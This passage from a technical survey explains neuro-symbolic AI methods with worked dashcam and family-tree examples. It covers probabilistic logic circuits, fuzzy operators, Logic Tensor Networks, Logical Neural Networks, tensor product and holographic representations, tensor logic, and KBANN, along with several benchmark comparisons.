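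This formula has two useful properties. The alternatives on either side of an "or" can never both be true, and the parts on either side of an "and" share no concepts. A program can now safely replace "or" with + and "and" with ×:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) explain in *KLay* that compiling rules into a circuit is #P-hard, but evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size. A system compiles the rules once and reuses the circuit for every image and training step, so compiling can save time overall.

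The circuit may still be enormous. In Maene and colleagues' version of the addition task, it has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. Nobody can read a circuit with a million nodes, so an inspector reads the short program it came from and trusts the compiler to preserve its meaning. This trust is reasonable because the conversion is exact, and a program can test the circuit against the original rules on as many scenes as the inspector likes.

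### Semantic loss

Semantic loss uses the same sum as a training penalty:

semantic loss = −log Σ 1{(c, y) ⊨ K} · p(c | x)

The penalty is −log 0.92 ≈ 0.08 for a picture labelled "stop" and −log 0.08 ≈ 2.53 for one labelled "go". DeepProbLog would minimize the same quantities. The designer adds the semantic loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the ordinary training error. The trained network answers without the rules, so the designer can discard the circuit after training to save memory.

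A network is guaranteed to obey the rules only if its semantic loss reaches exactly zero, and Marconato and colleagues point out that even this guarantee may not extend to new images. They also cite a result that semantic loss and DeepProbLog-style systems both produce concept extractors that comply with the rules when training is perfect. The choice between the two methods therefore matters most when training is imperfect.

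A penalty of this kind does not need labels. Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLog*, a software library for such systems, apply it to a classifier with three classes and the constraints A ⇒ B and C ⇒ B. In the dashcam setting, "red light" and "green light" would each imply "traffic light". Suppose the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8. The constraints hold if there is a traffic light, or if all three are absent:

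0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.854

The penalty is −log 0.854 ≈ 0.16. Reducing it raises the network's output for "traffic light" and lowers its outputs for the two colours. The network can learn this from unannotated pictures.

### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic computes the value of a formula from the values of its parts, one connective at a time. It never considers whole scenes, so it avoids the expensive sum. But there are several ways to define "or". They agree with ordinary logic when every input is 0 or 1, and differ in between:

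| Definition of a ∨ b | 0.9 ∨ 0.2 | A ∨ A, with A = 0.2 | A ∨ ¬A, with A = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel: max(a, b) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product: a + b − ab | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Łukasiewicz: min(1, a + b) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| For comparison: probability | 0.92 | 0.2 | 1 |

The three values in the first column can also be read as probabilities of having to stop. The probability would be 0.9 if pedestrians appeared only when the light was red, 0.92 if pedestrians and red lights were independent, and 1 if they overlapped as little as possible. Choosing an operator is therefore a little like making one assumption about how concepts occur together and applying it everywhere.

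No single assumption can be right in every case, as the other columns show. "A or A" means the same as "A", but the product operator raises 0.2 to 0.36 because it treats the two occurrences as separate evidence. The Gödel operator correctly leaves the value at 0.2, but it gives "A or not A" only 0.8, although that formula is always true.

Repetition is common in real rule bases. Suppose two engineers each add "stop at a red light" to the dashcam's rules. Under the product operator, the value of "stop" rises from 0.92 to

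1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.992

although the rules mean the same as before. In probabilistic logic it stays at 0.92, because each scene either contains a red light or does not. Marconato and colleagues list this dependence on wording among the drawbacks of fuzzy methods. They add that, for some rules, the values with the highest fuzzy score do not correspond to any true-or-false solution.

Fenske, Schellhorn and colleagues, in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, express probabilities and degrees of truth in one mathematical framework and conclude that the difference between them is not fundamental. In their account, DeepProbLog and its main fuzzy rival share the formula a + b − ab for "or". However, for probabilities that formula is correct only when the two statements being combined are independent, and two occurrences of the same concept never are. DeepProbLog gives the right answer because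 it compiles the whole logical formula before it multiplies anything. For someone building a system, that extra step makes a large difference, both to what the result means and to how much computation it takes.

### Logic Tensor Networks

The fuzzy rival is Logic Tensor Networks. It takes the outputs of neural networks as degrees of truth and, in the version Fenske and colleagues describe, combines them with these operators:

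- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: ab
- a or b: a + b − ab
- if a then b: 1 − a + ab

Every operator is smooth, so the system can learn by gradient descent. Marconato and colleagues give the training loss as 1 minus the average degree to which the examples satisfy the rules. A dashcam image labelled "stop" satisfies the rule to degree 0.92, so the loss is 0.08.

For the awning picture with the label "go", the rule is satisfied to degree 0.08, and the derivative with respect to "red light" is −0.8, compared with −10 for the probabilistic loss. The probabilistic loss gives a stronger correction because its logarithm makes confident mistakes count more heavily than a plain average does. Marconato and colleagues report that Logic Tensor Networks are more prone than probabilistic methods to getting stuck in poor solutions, and these weak corrections may be part of the reason.

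Statements about "some" or "all" objects need an operator too. For "some", Logic Tensor Networks use a generalized mean of n values:

((a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Suppose an image contains ten lamps. One is red to degree 0.9 and the other nine to degree 0.1. With p = 2, "some lamp is red" has a value of 0.3, and removing eight of the other lamps would raise it to 0.64. A larger p brings the value closer to the maximum; p = 10 gives 0.71 for the ten lamps. If the degrees were independent probabilities, the probability that at least one of the ten lamps is red would be 0.96, and removing lamps could only lower it. Someone who reads "some lamp is red: 0.3" in a log would probably conclude that the network had missed the red lamp, when it had detected the lamp well and the averaging had lowered the value.

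### Logical Neural Networks

A single degree of truth can't distinguish "half true" from "unknown". Logical Neural Networks, which Ryan Riegel and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2020, instead give every formula a lower and an upper bound. The bounds are [0, 1] when nothing is known about the formula, and evidence narrows them. Each concept and connective has its own neuron, so the network has the same structure as the rules. Learned weights let some inputs count more than others, while restrictions on the weights ensure that an "or" neuron behaves as "or" when its inputs are clearly true or clearly false.

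Suppose a parked van blocks the dashcam's view of the pavement. "Red light" has the bounds [0.1, 0.1] and "pedestrian" has [0, 1]. With the Łukasiewicz "or" and equal weights, the lower bound for "stop" is 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 and the upper bound is min(1, 0.1 + 1) = 1. An inspector can see from the wide interval that the system has too little information to decide. A system with single values would need a number for "pedestrian", and a 0.5 entered for lack of information would look the same as a measured 0.5.

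Inference also runs from a formula down to its parts. If a human driver stops, "stop" gets the bounds [1, 1]. Since 0.1 plus the value of "pedestrian" must be at least 1, the lower bound of "pedestrian" rises to 0.9. If the van then drives off and the detector reports that "pedestrian" is at most 0.2, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. The network can flag this contradiction and show where it arose. In this case the detector may be right and the rule wrong, because the driver could have stopped for an ambulance. A system that stores one number per formula would tend to average the conflicting values, which would hide the contradiction.

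Baaj and Marquis also use two numbers, but take them from possibility theory, which was designed for uncertainty that comes from ignorance. They convert the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 into possibilities of 1 and 0.1. The dashcam car may go only if there is no red light (possibility 0.1) and no pedestrian (possibility 1). The possibility of "go" is the smaller of the two, 0.1, so "stop" is certain to degree 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Inference takes little computation because it needs only minimums and maximums, and each rule can have its own degree of certainty. Learning is harder because ordinary gradient methods do not apply directly to minimums and maximums. Baaj and Marquis therefore find the rules' certainties by solving equations, and they train the neural network separately, using concept labels that DeepProbLog does not need.

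### Guarantees and what an inspector sees

A DeepProbLog-style system gives zero probability to any action that the rules forbid given the concepts. Marconato and colleagues place Logic Tensor Networks between such a system and semantic loss, because these networks use the rules when answering but can still produce inconsistent output. Abductive learning keeps the rules in their original true-or-false form, so it needs neither probabilities nor degrees of truth.

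Even with exact rules, two systems can draw opposite conclusions from the same concept values. Suppose "red light" and "pedestrian" both have a value of 0.4. DeepProbLog computes

P(stop) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

and the car stops. Logic Tensor Networks, as Marconato and colleagues describe them, first settle on the most probable concepts, which are "no red light" and "no pedestrian", and then pick the action that best fits. The car goes. For a car, stopping is clearly the better answer. But the DeepProbLog log may confuse an inspector, because both concepts look absent and the car stopped anyway. The log should therefore include the probability of each scene as well as the most likely value of each concept.

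A designer can also use probabilities to account for how bad each kind of error is. If failing to stop is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever P(stop) exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A degree of truth can't be used this way, because a value of 0.92 does not mean that stopping is right in 92 of 100 such cases.

That advantage depends on the network's probabilities being accurate. If only 70% of lights that score 0.9 are red, the correct figure for "stop" is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, but the circuit will compute 0.92 even though its arithmetic is correct. A team that plans to act on these figures should first check on labelled images how often lights that score 0.9 are red.

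### Speed in practice

Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, timed three general-purpose systems on the same tasks. Besides DeepProbLog, they tested Scallop, which uses a simpler logic language and can keep only the most probable proofs, and DomiKnowS, which treats rules as constraints for an optimizer. The figures are milliseconds per training example:

| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
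|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 5.8 | 6.5 | 37.7 |
| Recognizing people and workplaces | 20.7 | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| Properties of number lists | 5.5 | 0.9 | 77.5 |
| "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" | 755.1 | 13.2 | 81.0 |

The last task involves several objects and the relations between them, so DeepProbLog has many more proofs to combine.

Such rankings depend heavily on the set-up. In Maene and colleagues' test on single digits, DeepProbLog took 242 seconds for one pass through the training data and Scallop took 52. On two-digit numbers, DeepProbLog took 323 seconds and Scallop took 601. Valentin and colleagues, however, found Scallop about 20 times as fast per example on two-digit numbers. A team choosing a framework would do better to time the candidates on its own rules than to rely on any of these tables.

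Much of the delay in older systems came from poor use of hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) work best on large, regular blocks of numbers, but circuits are irregular, and many systems evaluate them one node at a time. KLay sorts the nodes into layers so that a GPU can compute each layer at once. One test used a circuit with more than a million nodes to find easy routes across a map from the game Warcraft. The node-by-node method took 11,485 milliseconds per batch on an ordinary processor and even longer on a GPU. KLay took 1.59 milliseconds on the GPU, less than the neural network's 2.80. *Lobster* (2025) does something similar for Scallop-style logic programs and reports large speed-ups over Scallop. Tensor logic goes further by writing the rules themselves as array operations.

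Faster hardware shortens inference time but does not stop it from growing with the size of the problem. Manhaeve and colleagues report that DeepLog on a GPU answers a one-digit addition query in 0.56 microseconds, compared with 6 milliseconds for DeepProbLog. For four-digit numbers, DeepLog needs 54 milliseconds, about 96,000 times as long as for one-digit numbers.

Valentin and colleagues instead try to avoid building the full formula. Their method, DPNL, fixes one concept at a time and asks a helper program, called an oracle, whether the answer is already settled. In the dashcam example it would proceed as follows:

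1. Set "red light" to true. The car must stop whatever the value of "pedestrian", so the whole branch counts, and P(stop) is at least 0.9.
2. Set "red light" to false. The answer is still open, so fix "pedestrian" as well.
3. With a pedestrian, the car must stop. This adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and P(stop) is now at least 0.92.
4. Without a pedestrian, the car may go. This rules out the remaining 0.08, so P(stop) is exactly 0.92.

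The search can stop early and still give a guaranteed interval. After the first step, P(stop) lies between 0.9 and 1, which is enough to decide to brake. Scallop's shortcut gives no such interval. If it keeps only the best proof, it returns 0.9 for "stop" without indicating how much it left out.

On the addition of longer numbers, Valentin and colleagues measured the following accuracies:

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
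|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91% | 87% | 83% | timed out |
| DPNL, stopped early | 91% | 86% | 83% | 72% |
| DeepProbLog | 91% | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop, most probable proofs only | 83% | 75% | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI, "explain" version | 90% | 77% | 66% | 70% |

A-NeSI trains a second neural network to approximate the sum, with no bound on the error. Valentin and colleagues gave it the same short training as the other methods, while its developers report 93% accuracy for four digits after much longer training. All methods had more training for eight digits, which is why A-NeSI does better there than on four. On eight digits, it was also more than 50 times as fast as DPNL and far more consistent between runs.

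Stopping too early can reduce accuracy. When DPNL was used to judge whether 4 × 4 Sudoku grids were valid, accuracy was 88% with a limit of 0.08 seconds per example, but 53%, close to guessing, with a limit of 0.06 seconds. The intervals were still correct at 0.06 seconds, but apparently too wide for the network to learn from.

The choice of method matters less on small problems. One task was to identify 11 plant species from three leaf features, which allow only 120 combinations. DPNL reached 81% accuracy, and REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that treats the rules as a black box, reached 80% in less time. DeepProbLog reached only 43%. DeepProbLog and exact DPNL both compute exact probabilities, so the gap probably comes from the implementation or training settings rather than from probabilistic logic itself.

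In complete applications, the symbolic part often takes a large share of the running time. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) profiled six systems, most of which combine a language model with logical or probabilistic reasoning. The reasoning took between 35% and 64% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, Google's geometry prover, it took 64% of the time but performed only 19% of the arithmetic, because the processor spent much of the time waiting for data. Replacing the language model with a smaller one in two of the systems left accuracy stable but raised the symbolic share to between 65% and 69%, and this share will grow as language models need less computation. Wan and colleagues also designed a chip for this kind of work that runs 12 to 50 times as fast as desktop and embedded GPUs.

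## Storing symbolic structure in vectors and tensors

The systems described so far keep their rules in symbolic form and attach numbers to them. Another design stores the structure itself, meaning which element fills which position, as an array of numbers. A program can then reason with the same additions and multiplications as a neural network, but a person may have to decode a stored fact before reading it.

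### The binding problem

The simplest way to store several symbols in one vector is to add up their vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" gets the same code as "dogs chase cats", 4 − 7 the same code as 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" the same code as "if Q, then P". In the dashcam system, a red light beside a green car would get the same code as a green light beside a red car, although the car has to stop only in the first case. The binding problem is the task of recording which items belong together.

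One solution is to reserve a separate block of numbers for each position. NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven blocks for seven letters and no room for an eighth. Another is to give every combination of word and position, such as "cats as subject" or "cats as object", its own vector. With 50,000 words and ten positions, that takes 500,000 vectors, and nothing the network learns about cats as subjects carries over to cats as objects.

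### Tensor product representations

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, instead computes the code for a combination from one vector for the element, called the filler, and one for its position, called the role. The method has three steps:

1. Give each filler and each role a vector.
2. Bind each filler f to its role r with the outer product f ⊗ r, a table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r.
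3. Add up the tables.

Take the fillers a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), and let the roles "first" and "second" be r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (1, 1). To store "a first, b second", compute

a ⊗ r₁ = the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0)

b ⊗ r₂ = the matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, 1)

sum = the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1)

The opposite order, "b first, a second", gives the rows (4, 1) and (3, 2). Adding the fillers without their roles gives (4, 3) for both orders.

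Getting a filler back is called unbinding. It needs a vector whose dot product with the wanted role is 1 and with every other role is 0. (A dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds the results.) For the first role, that vector is (1, −1):

(4 × 1 + 3 × (−1), 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 2) = a

Multiplying the matrix by (0, 1) recovers b in the same way.

Smolensky proves that recovery is exact if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two numbers therefore allow at most two roles. Suppose a designer adds a third role, (0, 1), with filler c. This role equals r₂ − r₁, so multiplying by (1, −1) now returns a − c, and no other vector can isolate a.

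A program can also multiply the matrix by the role vector, which avoids computing the unbinding vector. In the example this returns (4, 3), which is a + b, because the two roles overlap. Smolensky calls the unwanted part intrusion. It is zero if the roles are perpendicular and usually small if they are random vectors with many entries, which are nearly perpendicular.

Storing two sentences in the same matrix can break the condition of one filler per role. If a program adds the codes for "cats chase dogs" and "cows eat grass", querying the subject role returns cats + cows. The sum is identical to the one for "cats eat grass" and "cows chase dogs", so the binding problem returns at the level of sentences, and the matrix doesn't record which words belong together. Smolensky describes the same confusion for pairs of letters. Defining a role by the neighbouring letter, such as "followed by b",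 keeps the pairs distinct but causes other confusions when the same letters recur in the same context.

Nested structures also need a lot of space. Binding a filler of 512 numbers to a role of 512 numbers produces 262,144 numbers, and binding the result to another such role produces about 134 million.

### Keeping the size fixed

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoids this growth by compressing the outer product. The method, circular convolution, adds its entries together in groups. For two vectors c and x with three numbers each, the nine products become three sums:

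t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂

t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂

t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

The result is as long as each input, so it can serve as a filler in a larger structure.

Compression loses information, and decoding is therefore only approximate. Plate's analysis assumes random vectors of n numbers, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/n. Decoding x from t with the help of c then gives

(1 + ξ)x + η

where ξ is a random error in the overall scale, with a variance of 2/n, and η is noise with a variance of (n − 1)/n² in each number. That is almost exactly the variance of the numbers in x, so the noise is about as large as the signal however long the vectors are. Longer vectors help in another way, by making it less likely that the noise happens to resemble a different item. The decoded vector is a poor copy of x, but it is good enough for picking x out of a list. Plate therefore adds a clean-up memory,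 which holds every item the system can produce and returns the one closest to the noisy result.

In a simulation with 512 numbers per vector, Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" as

(eat + agent ⊗ Mark + object ⊗ the fish) / √3

where ⊗ now stands for circular convolution. Asked for the agent, the clean-up memory gave Mark a similarity score of 0.62, John 0.47 and Paul 0.41. John and Paul scored high because Plate had built all three vectors from a shared "person" component. For the object of "John ate", which has none, the best score was only 0.07, so a low score can indicate an empty role.

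Plate then stored the sentence about Mark inside "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", again in 512 numbers. Extracting the eater directly still ranked Mark first, but with a score of only 0.27 against 0.23 for the next candidate. Extracting the inner sentence first, cleaning it up and then extracting its agent gives a clearer answer but takes an extra step.

A program can also compare whole sentences without decoding them. "John saw the fish" had a similarity of 0.71 to "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 to "The fish saw John", which contains the same words.

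Plate also gives an approximate formula for the length a vector needs:

n = 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / (30q⁴))

Here k is the number of stored pairs, m is the number of items in the clean-up memory, and q is the probability of a decoding error. With 1,024 items and a 1% chance of error, storing three pairs takes a vector of about 365 numbers, and storing ten takes about 1,057. The formula assumes that the items are unrelated, so similar items such as Mark and John need longer vectors.

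*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) compares tensor products and circular convolution as ways of approximating the internal vectors of trained networks. Circular convolution needed larger dimensions than tensor products did, and with 60 dimensions it learned only one of two workable ways of assigning roles. It still needed fewer parameters overall.

### Rules as tensor operations

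These methods store structures, but a reasoning system also has to apply rules to them. *Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) proposes a programming language that uses a single kind of equation for both. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a vector is a tensor with one index and a matrix is one with two. The language represents a relation between two things as a matrix of zeros and ones, and a relation between three things as a tensor with three indices.

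Suppose Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cy's parent. The parent matrix P has a row for each possible parent and a column for each possible child:

| | Ann | Bob | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule for grandparents is

Parent(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, z) → Grandparent(x, z)

and the corresponding tensor equation is

G[x, z] = H( Σ P[x, y] · P[y, z] ), summed over all people y

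The product P[x, y] · P[y, z] is 1 only if both facts hold, so multiplication does the work of "and". The sum checks every possible person in the middle. H is a threshold that turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 as it is. For Ann and Cy, the sum is

0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

and the middle term shows that the link runs through Bob. All other entries of G are 0.

The threshold matters when a conclusion has several derivations. In the earlier rule about drugs, if aspirin targets two genes that are both associated with a symptom, the sum is 2, and H reduces it to 1.

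For rules that feed into themselves, such as "a parent of an ancestor is an ancestor", the program repeats the multiplication until nothing new appears. Sato (2016), in *A Linear Algebraic Approach to Datalog Evaluation*, found a shortcut for some of these rules, using a small number ε and the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

(I − εP)⁻¹ εP

With ε = 0.5, the entries for the family above are 0.5 for Ann and Bob, 0.5 for Bob and Cy, and 0.25 for Ann and Cy. Every positive entry marks an ancestor. Sato's approach ran 10 to 10,000 times as fast as conventional logic systems on data that was not sparse.

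Writing rules as matrix products is older than tensor logic. *Simulating Petri nets with Boolean Matrix Logic Programming* (2024) traces compiling recursive rules into matrices back to 1989. Domingos's contribution is to make such equations the only construct in a language that also expresses neural networks. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can be written in about a dozen equations.

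Tensor logic can express the same facts and if-then rules as Datalog, a simple logic language without functions. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) confirms that its deductions are exact within a fixed set of entities, but points out that a fixed tensor cannot represent new ones. If Cy has a daughter, Dee, the written grandparent rule applies to her as soon as someone records that Cy is her parent. But the 3 × 3 matrix has no row for Dee, so a program outside the equations has to build a larger matrix.

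### From deduction to similarity

In the grandparent example, each person has a separate row, which amounts to giving Ann, Bob and Cy the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Domingos replaces these with embeddings. The parent relation then becomes a sum of outer products, one per fact:

Ann ⊗ Bob + Bob ⊗ Cy

This is a tensor product representation with the parent and the child in place of filler and role. To check whether Ann is Bob's parent, the program multiplies this matrix by Ann's vector on one side and Bob's on the other. The result is about 1 if the fact is stored and about 0 if not.

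With random embeddings, small overlaps between vectors cause errors. For a stored set of N objects in D dimensions, Domingos gives the standard deviation of the error as √(N/D) and uses a threshold of ½ to decide whether an object is in the set. In 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.1 for ten objects, so mistakes are very rare. For 100 objects it is 0.32, and about 6% of queries about absent objects would wrongly return "yes".

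Learned embeddings overlap for a different reason, since training gives similar entities similar vectors. Suppose the program also stores that Bea is Dan's parent, and that Bob's and Bea's vectors have a dot product of 0.8 while all other pairs are perpendicular. The grandparent rule looks for a person in the middle, and Bea now partly matches Bob. The results are

Grandparent(Ann, Cy) = 1

Grandparent(Ann, Dan) = 0.8

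The second conclusion is absurd, because Bea does not become Ann's child by resembling someone. The same behaviour is useful for the drug rule, because similar drugs often treat the same symptoms. But the 0.8 measures resemblance, not probability or degree of truth.

Domingos controls the amount of such borrowing by passing each rule's result through a sigmoid with a temperature T:

σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

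At T = 0, according to Domingos, reasoning is purely deductive, and raising T lets less and less similar entities borrow conclusions from each other. The formula does not achieve this by itself, because its midpoint is at x = 0. As T approaches 0, it turns every positive number into 1, including the 0.8 for Ann and Dan. It needs a cut-off above the similarity of any two different entities. With a cut-off of 0.9, the formula becomes σ(x − 0.9, T) and gives

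| Temperature | Ann and Cy (x = 1) | Ann and Dan (x = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Even with a cut-off, the rule can still accept a false conclusion, because it adds up all possible links. Two links through people who resemble each other to degree 0.5 would add up to 1 and be accepted as a proof. Rocha and colleagues describe the zero-temperature case as having perpendicular embeddings of length 1. Such embeddings restore strict deduction but remove the similarities they were meant to capture.

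Domingos suggests setting the temperature separately for each rule, with T = 0 for mathematical truths and a high T for rules that collect weak evidence. But if the two kinds of rule share embeddings, Bob and Bea are equally similar under both kinds. A builder could avoid this by storing each entity twice, with an exact vector for strict rules and a learned one for the rest.

### What has been demonstrated

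*Tensor Logic* contains no experiments. In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) built the first open-source implementation and tested three parts of the proposal.

The exact form worked as expected. From 1,727 parent-child links among 1,972 people in the Bible, the program derived 33,945 ancestor links in 74 rounds. It took 163 seconds on a data-centre GPU, which is slow for such a small family tree. Only about 0.04% of the parent matrix is filled, so multiplying the full matrix mostly processes zeros. Domingos proposes passing sparse tensors to a database engine or compressing them into dense ones, but this experiment tested neither.

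Shah and Zadrozny trained embeddings on 490 facts about which city is the capital of which country and which region each country is in. They then asked for the continents of seven of the 245 capitals in the data, which required chaining two relations, and all seven answers were correct. This shows that the method can work, but seven tests are too few to estimate its error rate well.

The third test was predicting missing links in FB15k-237, a standard knowledge graph with 14,541 entities and 237 relations. Tensor logic had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.307, a measure that is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TransE, an older method that stores relations as displacements, scores about 0.29, and the best methods reach 0.478.

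Shah and Zadrozny also removed 2,000 direct links from the graph and had the program predict half of them by chaining two relations they specified. The correct answer ranked first in 24% of cases and in the top ten in 52%. Each pair of relations came from a path in the original graph, so an exact 0/1 product would normally have included the correct answer, though perhaps among many others. Learned embeddings therefore made deduction less reliable on facts already in the graph, but unlike the exact product, they can rank answers and guess at missing facts.

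None of these experiments tested the most original part of the proposal, which is varying the temperature to move between deduction and analogy. They also left out negation and rules with branching conditions. Domingos's suggestion that tensor logic could stop language models from hallucinating is also untested. Even strict deduction would not detect a false fact in the database.

### Reading the stored structure

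How much a person can read depends on the form of storage:

| Form | Readable directly | What decoding requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 tensor | Every fact, given the names of the rows and columns | Nothing |
| Tensor product representation | Usually nothing | The role vectors, and a list of filler vectors with their names |
| Holographic reduced representation | Nothing | The role vectors and a clean-up memory |
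| Tensor logic with learned embeddings | The written rules, but not the stored facts | The embeddings, and a cut-off for deciding what counts as true |

A tensor product can be readable in special cases. McCoy and colleagues give an example with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, in which the pair CA is (3, 1). If a network stretches or rotates the space, a reader can no longer recognize the letters from the numbers, although the structure remains and a network can easily undo the change. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) points out that, in general, a reader must unbind a tensor product before learning anything about an individual object in it.

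Unbinding with the wrong roles gives wrong answers without warning. The matrix with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1) holds the fillers a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1) if the roles are (1, 0) and (1, 1), but it holds (4, 3) and (3, 1) if the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An inspector needs a reliable record of the roles, because the matrix doesn't show which reading is right. A clean-up memory can also mislead, because it can only return items on its list and may return a similar item if the true filler is missing.

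A program that knows the roles can make precise edits. To replace a with c = (0, 5) in the first role, it adds (c − a) ⊗ r₁ to the matrix. The rows become (3, 3) and (6, 1), and unbinding returns c for the first role and still returns b for the second. After the same edit in a holographic representation, unbinding returns only noisy approximations of c and b.

An engineer can also trace how a tensor logic program reached a conclusion, because the program can extract the result of any rule along the way. It can break down the 0.8 score for Ann and Dan into three steps: Ann is Bob's parent, Bea is Dan's parent, and Bob resembles Bea to degree 0.8. The engineer can then see that the last step is the bad one. However, the explanation does not show why training made Bob and Bea similar, and in a large database a score may be the sum of thousands of small resemblances.

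Similarity also makes facts harder to delete. A program can remove "Bob is Cy's parent" by subtracting Bob ⊗ Cy from the parent matrix, which leaves the other stored facts in place. But if the matrix also records Bea as Cy's parent, a query about Bob and Cy will still return 0.8.

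## Translating rules into a network and back out

Tensor products and tensor logic store facts in arrays whose layout a designer chose in advance. An older approach uses an ordinary neural network to revise rules. One program writes a set of rules into the network's weights, training adjusts the weights to fit data, and another program extracts the revised rules. If both translations preserved the rules' meaning, an engineer could start with rough rules and get better ones that are just as readable.

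### Writing a rule as weights

In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) describe KBANN, the best-known system for the first two steps. Each unit in its networks adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through a sigmoid:

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum − threshold))

KBANN creates a unit for a rule's conclusion. It gives each positive condition a weight of 4 and each negated condition a weight of −4, and sets the threshold to 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of positive conditions. The rule "stop if red light and not emergency" has one positive condition, so the threshold is 2. Here "emergency" covers cases such as a police officer waving cars through.

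| Red light | Emergency | Weighted sum − threshold | Output for "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 − 4 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | −4 − 2 = −6 | 0.002 |

The unit reproduces the rule if outputs above 0.5 count as true. For an "or", KBANN keeps the weights at 4 and sets the threshold to 2, however many conditions there are.

Towell and Shavlik chose the value 4 because it worked well in experiments. It is a compromise, since a false condition still produces an output of 0.12, and several of these can add up. If an "or" unit has five inputs at 0.12 each, it receives 5 × 4 × 0.12 = 2.4, which exceeds its threshold, so it fires even though all five conditions are false. Weights of 8 would prevent this, but they would push the outputs closer to 0 and 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and training is slower.

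Some rule sets need extra units. Suppose the car must stop if there is a traffic light and it is red, or if there is a pedestrian and the pedestrian is in the road. If all four conditions connect directly to "stop", the weights in each pair must add up to more than the threshold, so all four together must add up to more than twice the threshold. But the same four weights also form the pairs "traffic light, pedestrian" and "red, in the road", so at least one of those pairs must exceed the threshold too. The car might then stop for a red plastic bag in the road. KBANN avoids this by giving each rule its own hidden unit and joining the hidden units with an "or".

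Finally, KBANN adds any other inputs that an expert considers relevant, adds zero-weight links between neighbouring layers, and changes every weight by a tiny random amount. The new links have almost no effect at first, but training can strengthen them and so add conditions that were not in the original rules.

### Training and the original tests

A network built from rules gives confident answers from the start, including wrong ones. Suppose a unit outputs 0.88 when the correct answer is 0. With the usual squared error, the training signal at that unit is only 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.09. Towell and Shavlik used cross-entropy instead. This is the same kind of logarithmic loss as in probabilistic logic, and it gives a signal of 0.88.

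KBANN's developers tested it on DNA. One task was to recognize promoters, short sequences that mark where a gene begins, in a set of 53 positive and 53 negative examples. A colleague had taken 14 rules from the biological literature, but the rules required such exact matches that they rejected all 106 sequences. After training on 80 examples, KBANN had an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 14.2% for FOCL, a program that edits written rules directly.

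KBANN's advantage over an ordinary network was about 20 percentage points with very few examples and about four with the largest training set. On a second DNA task, which had 3,190 examples, KBANN again started about 20 points ahead but finished two points behind. The rules evidently made up for missing data, so they helped less as the amount of data grew. These results are mainly of historical interest, because modern networks are far larger and usually learn from far more examples.

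KBANN tolerated irrelevant conditions in its rules better than reversed ones. When Towell and Shavlik added one irrelevant condition for every two in the original promoter rules, KBANN still beat an ordinary network. It did worse than an ordinary network once they reversed 30% of the conditions, as in changing "red light" to "not red light".

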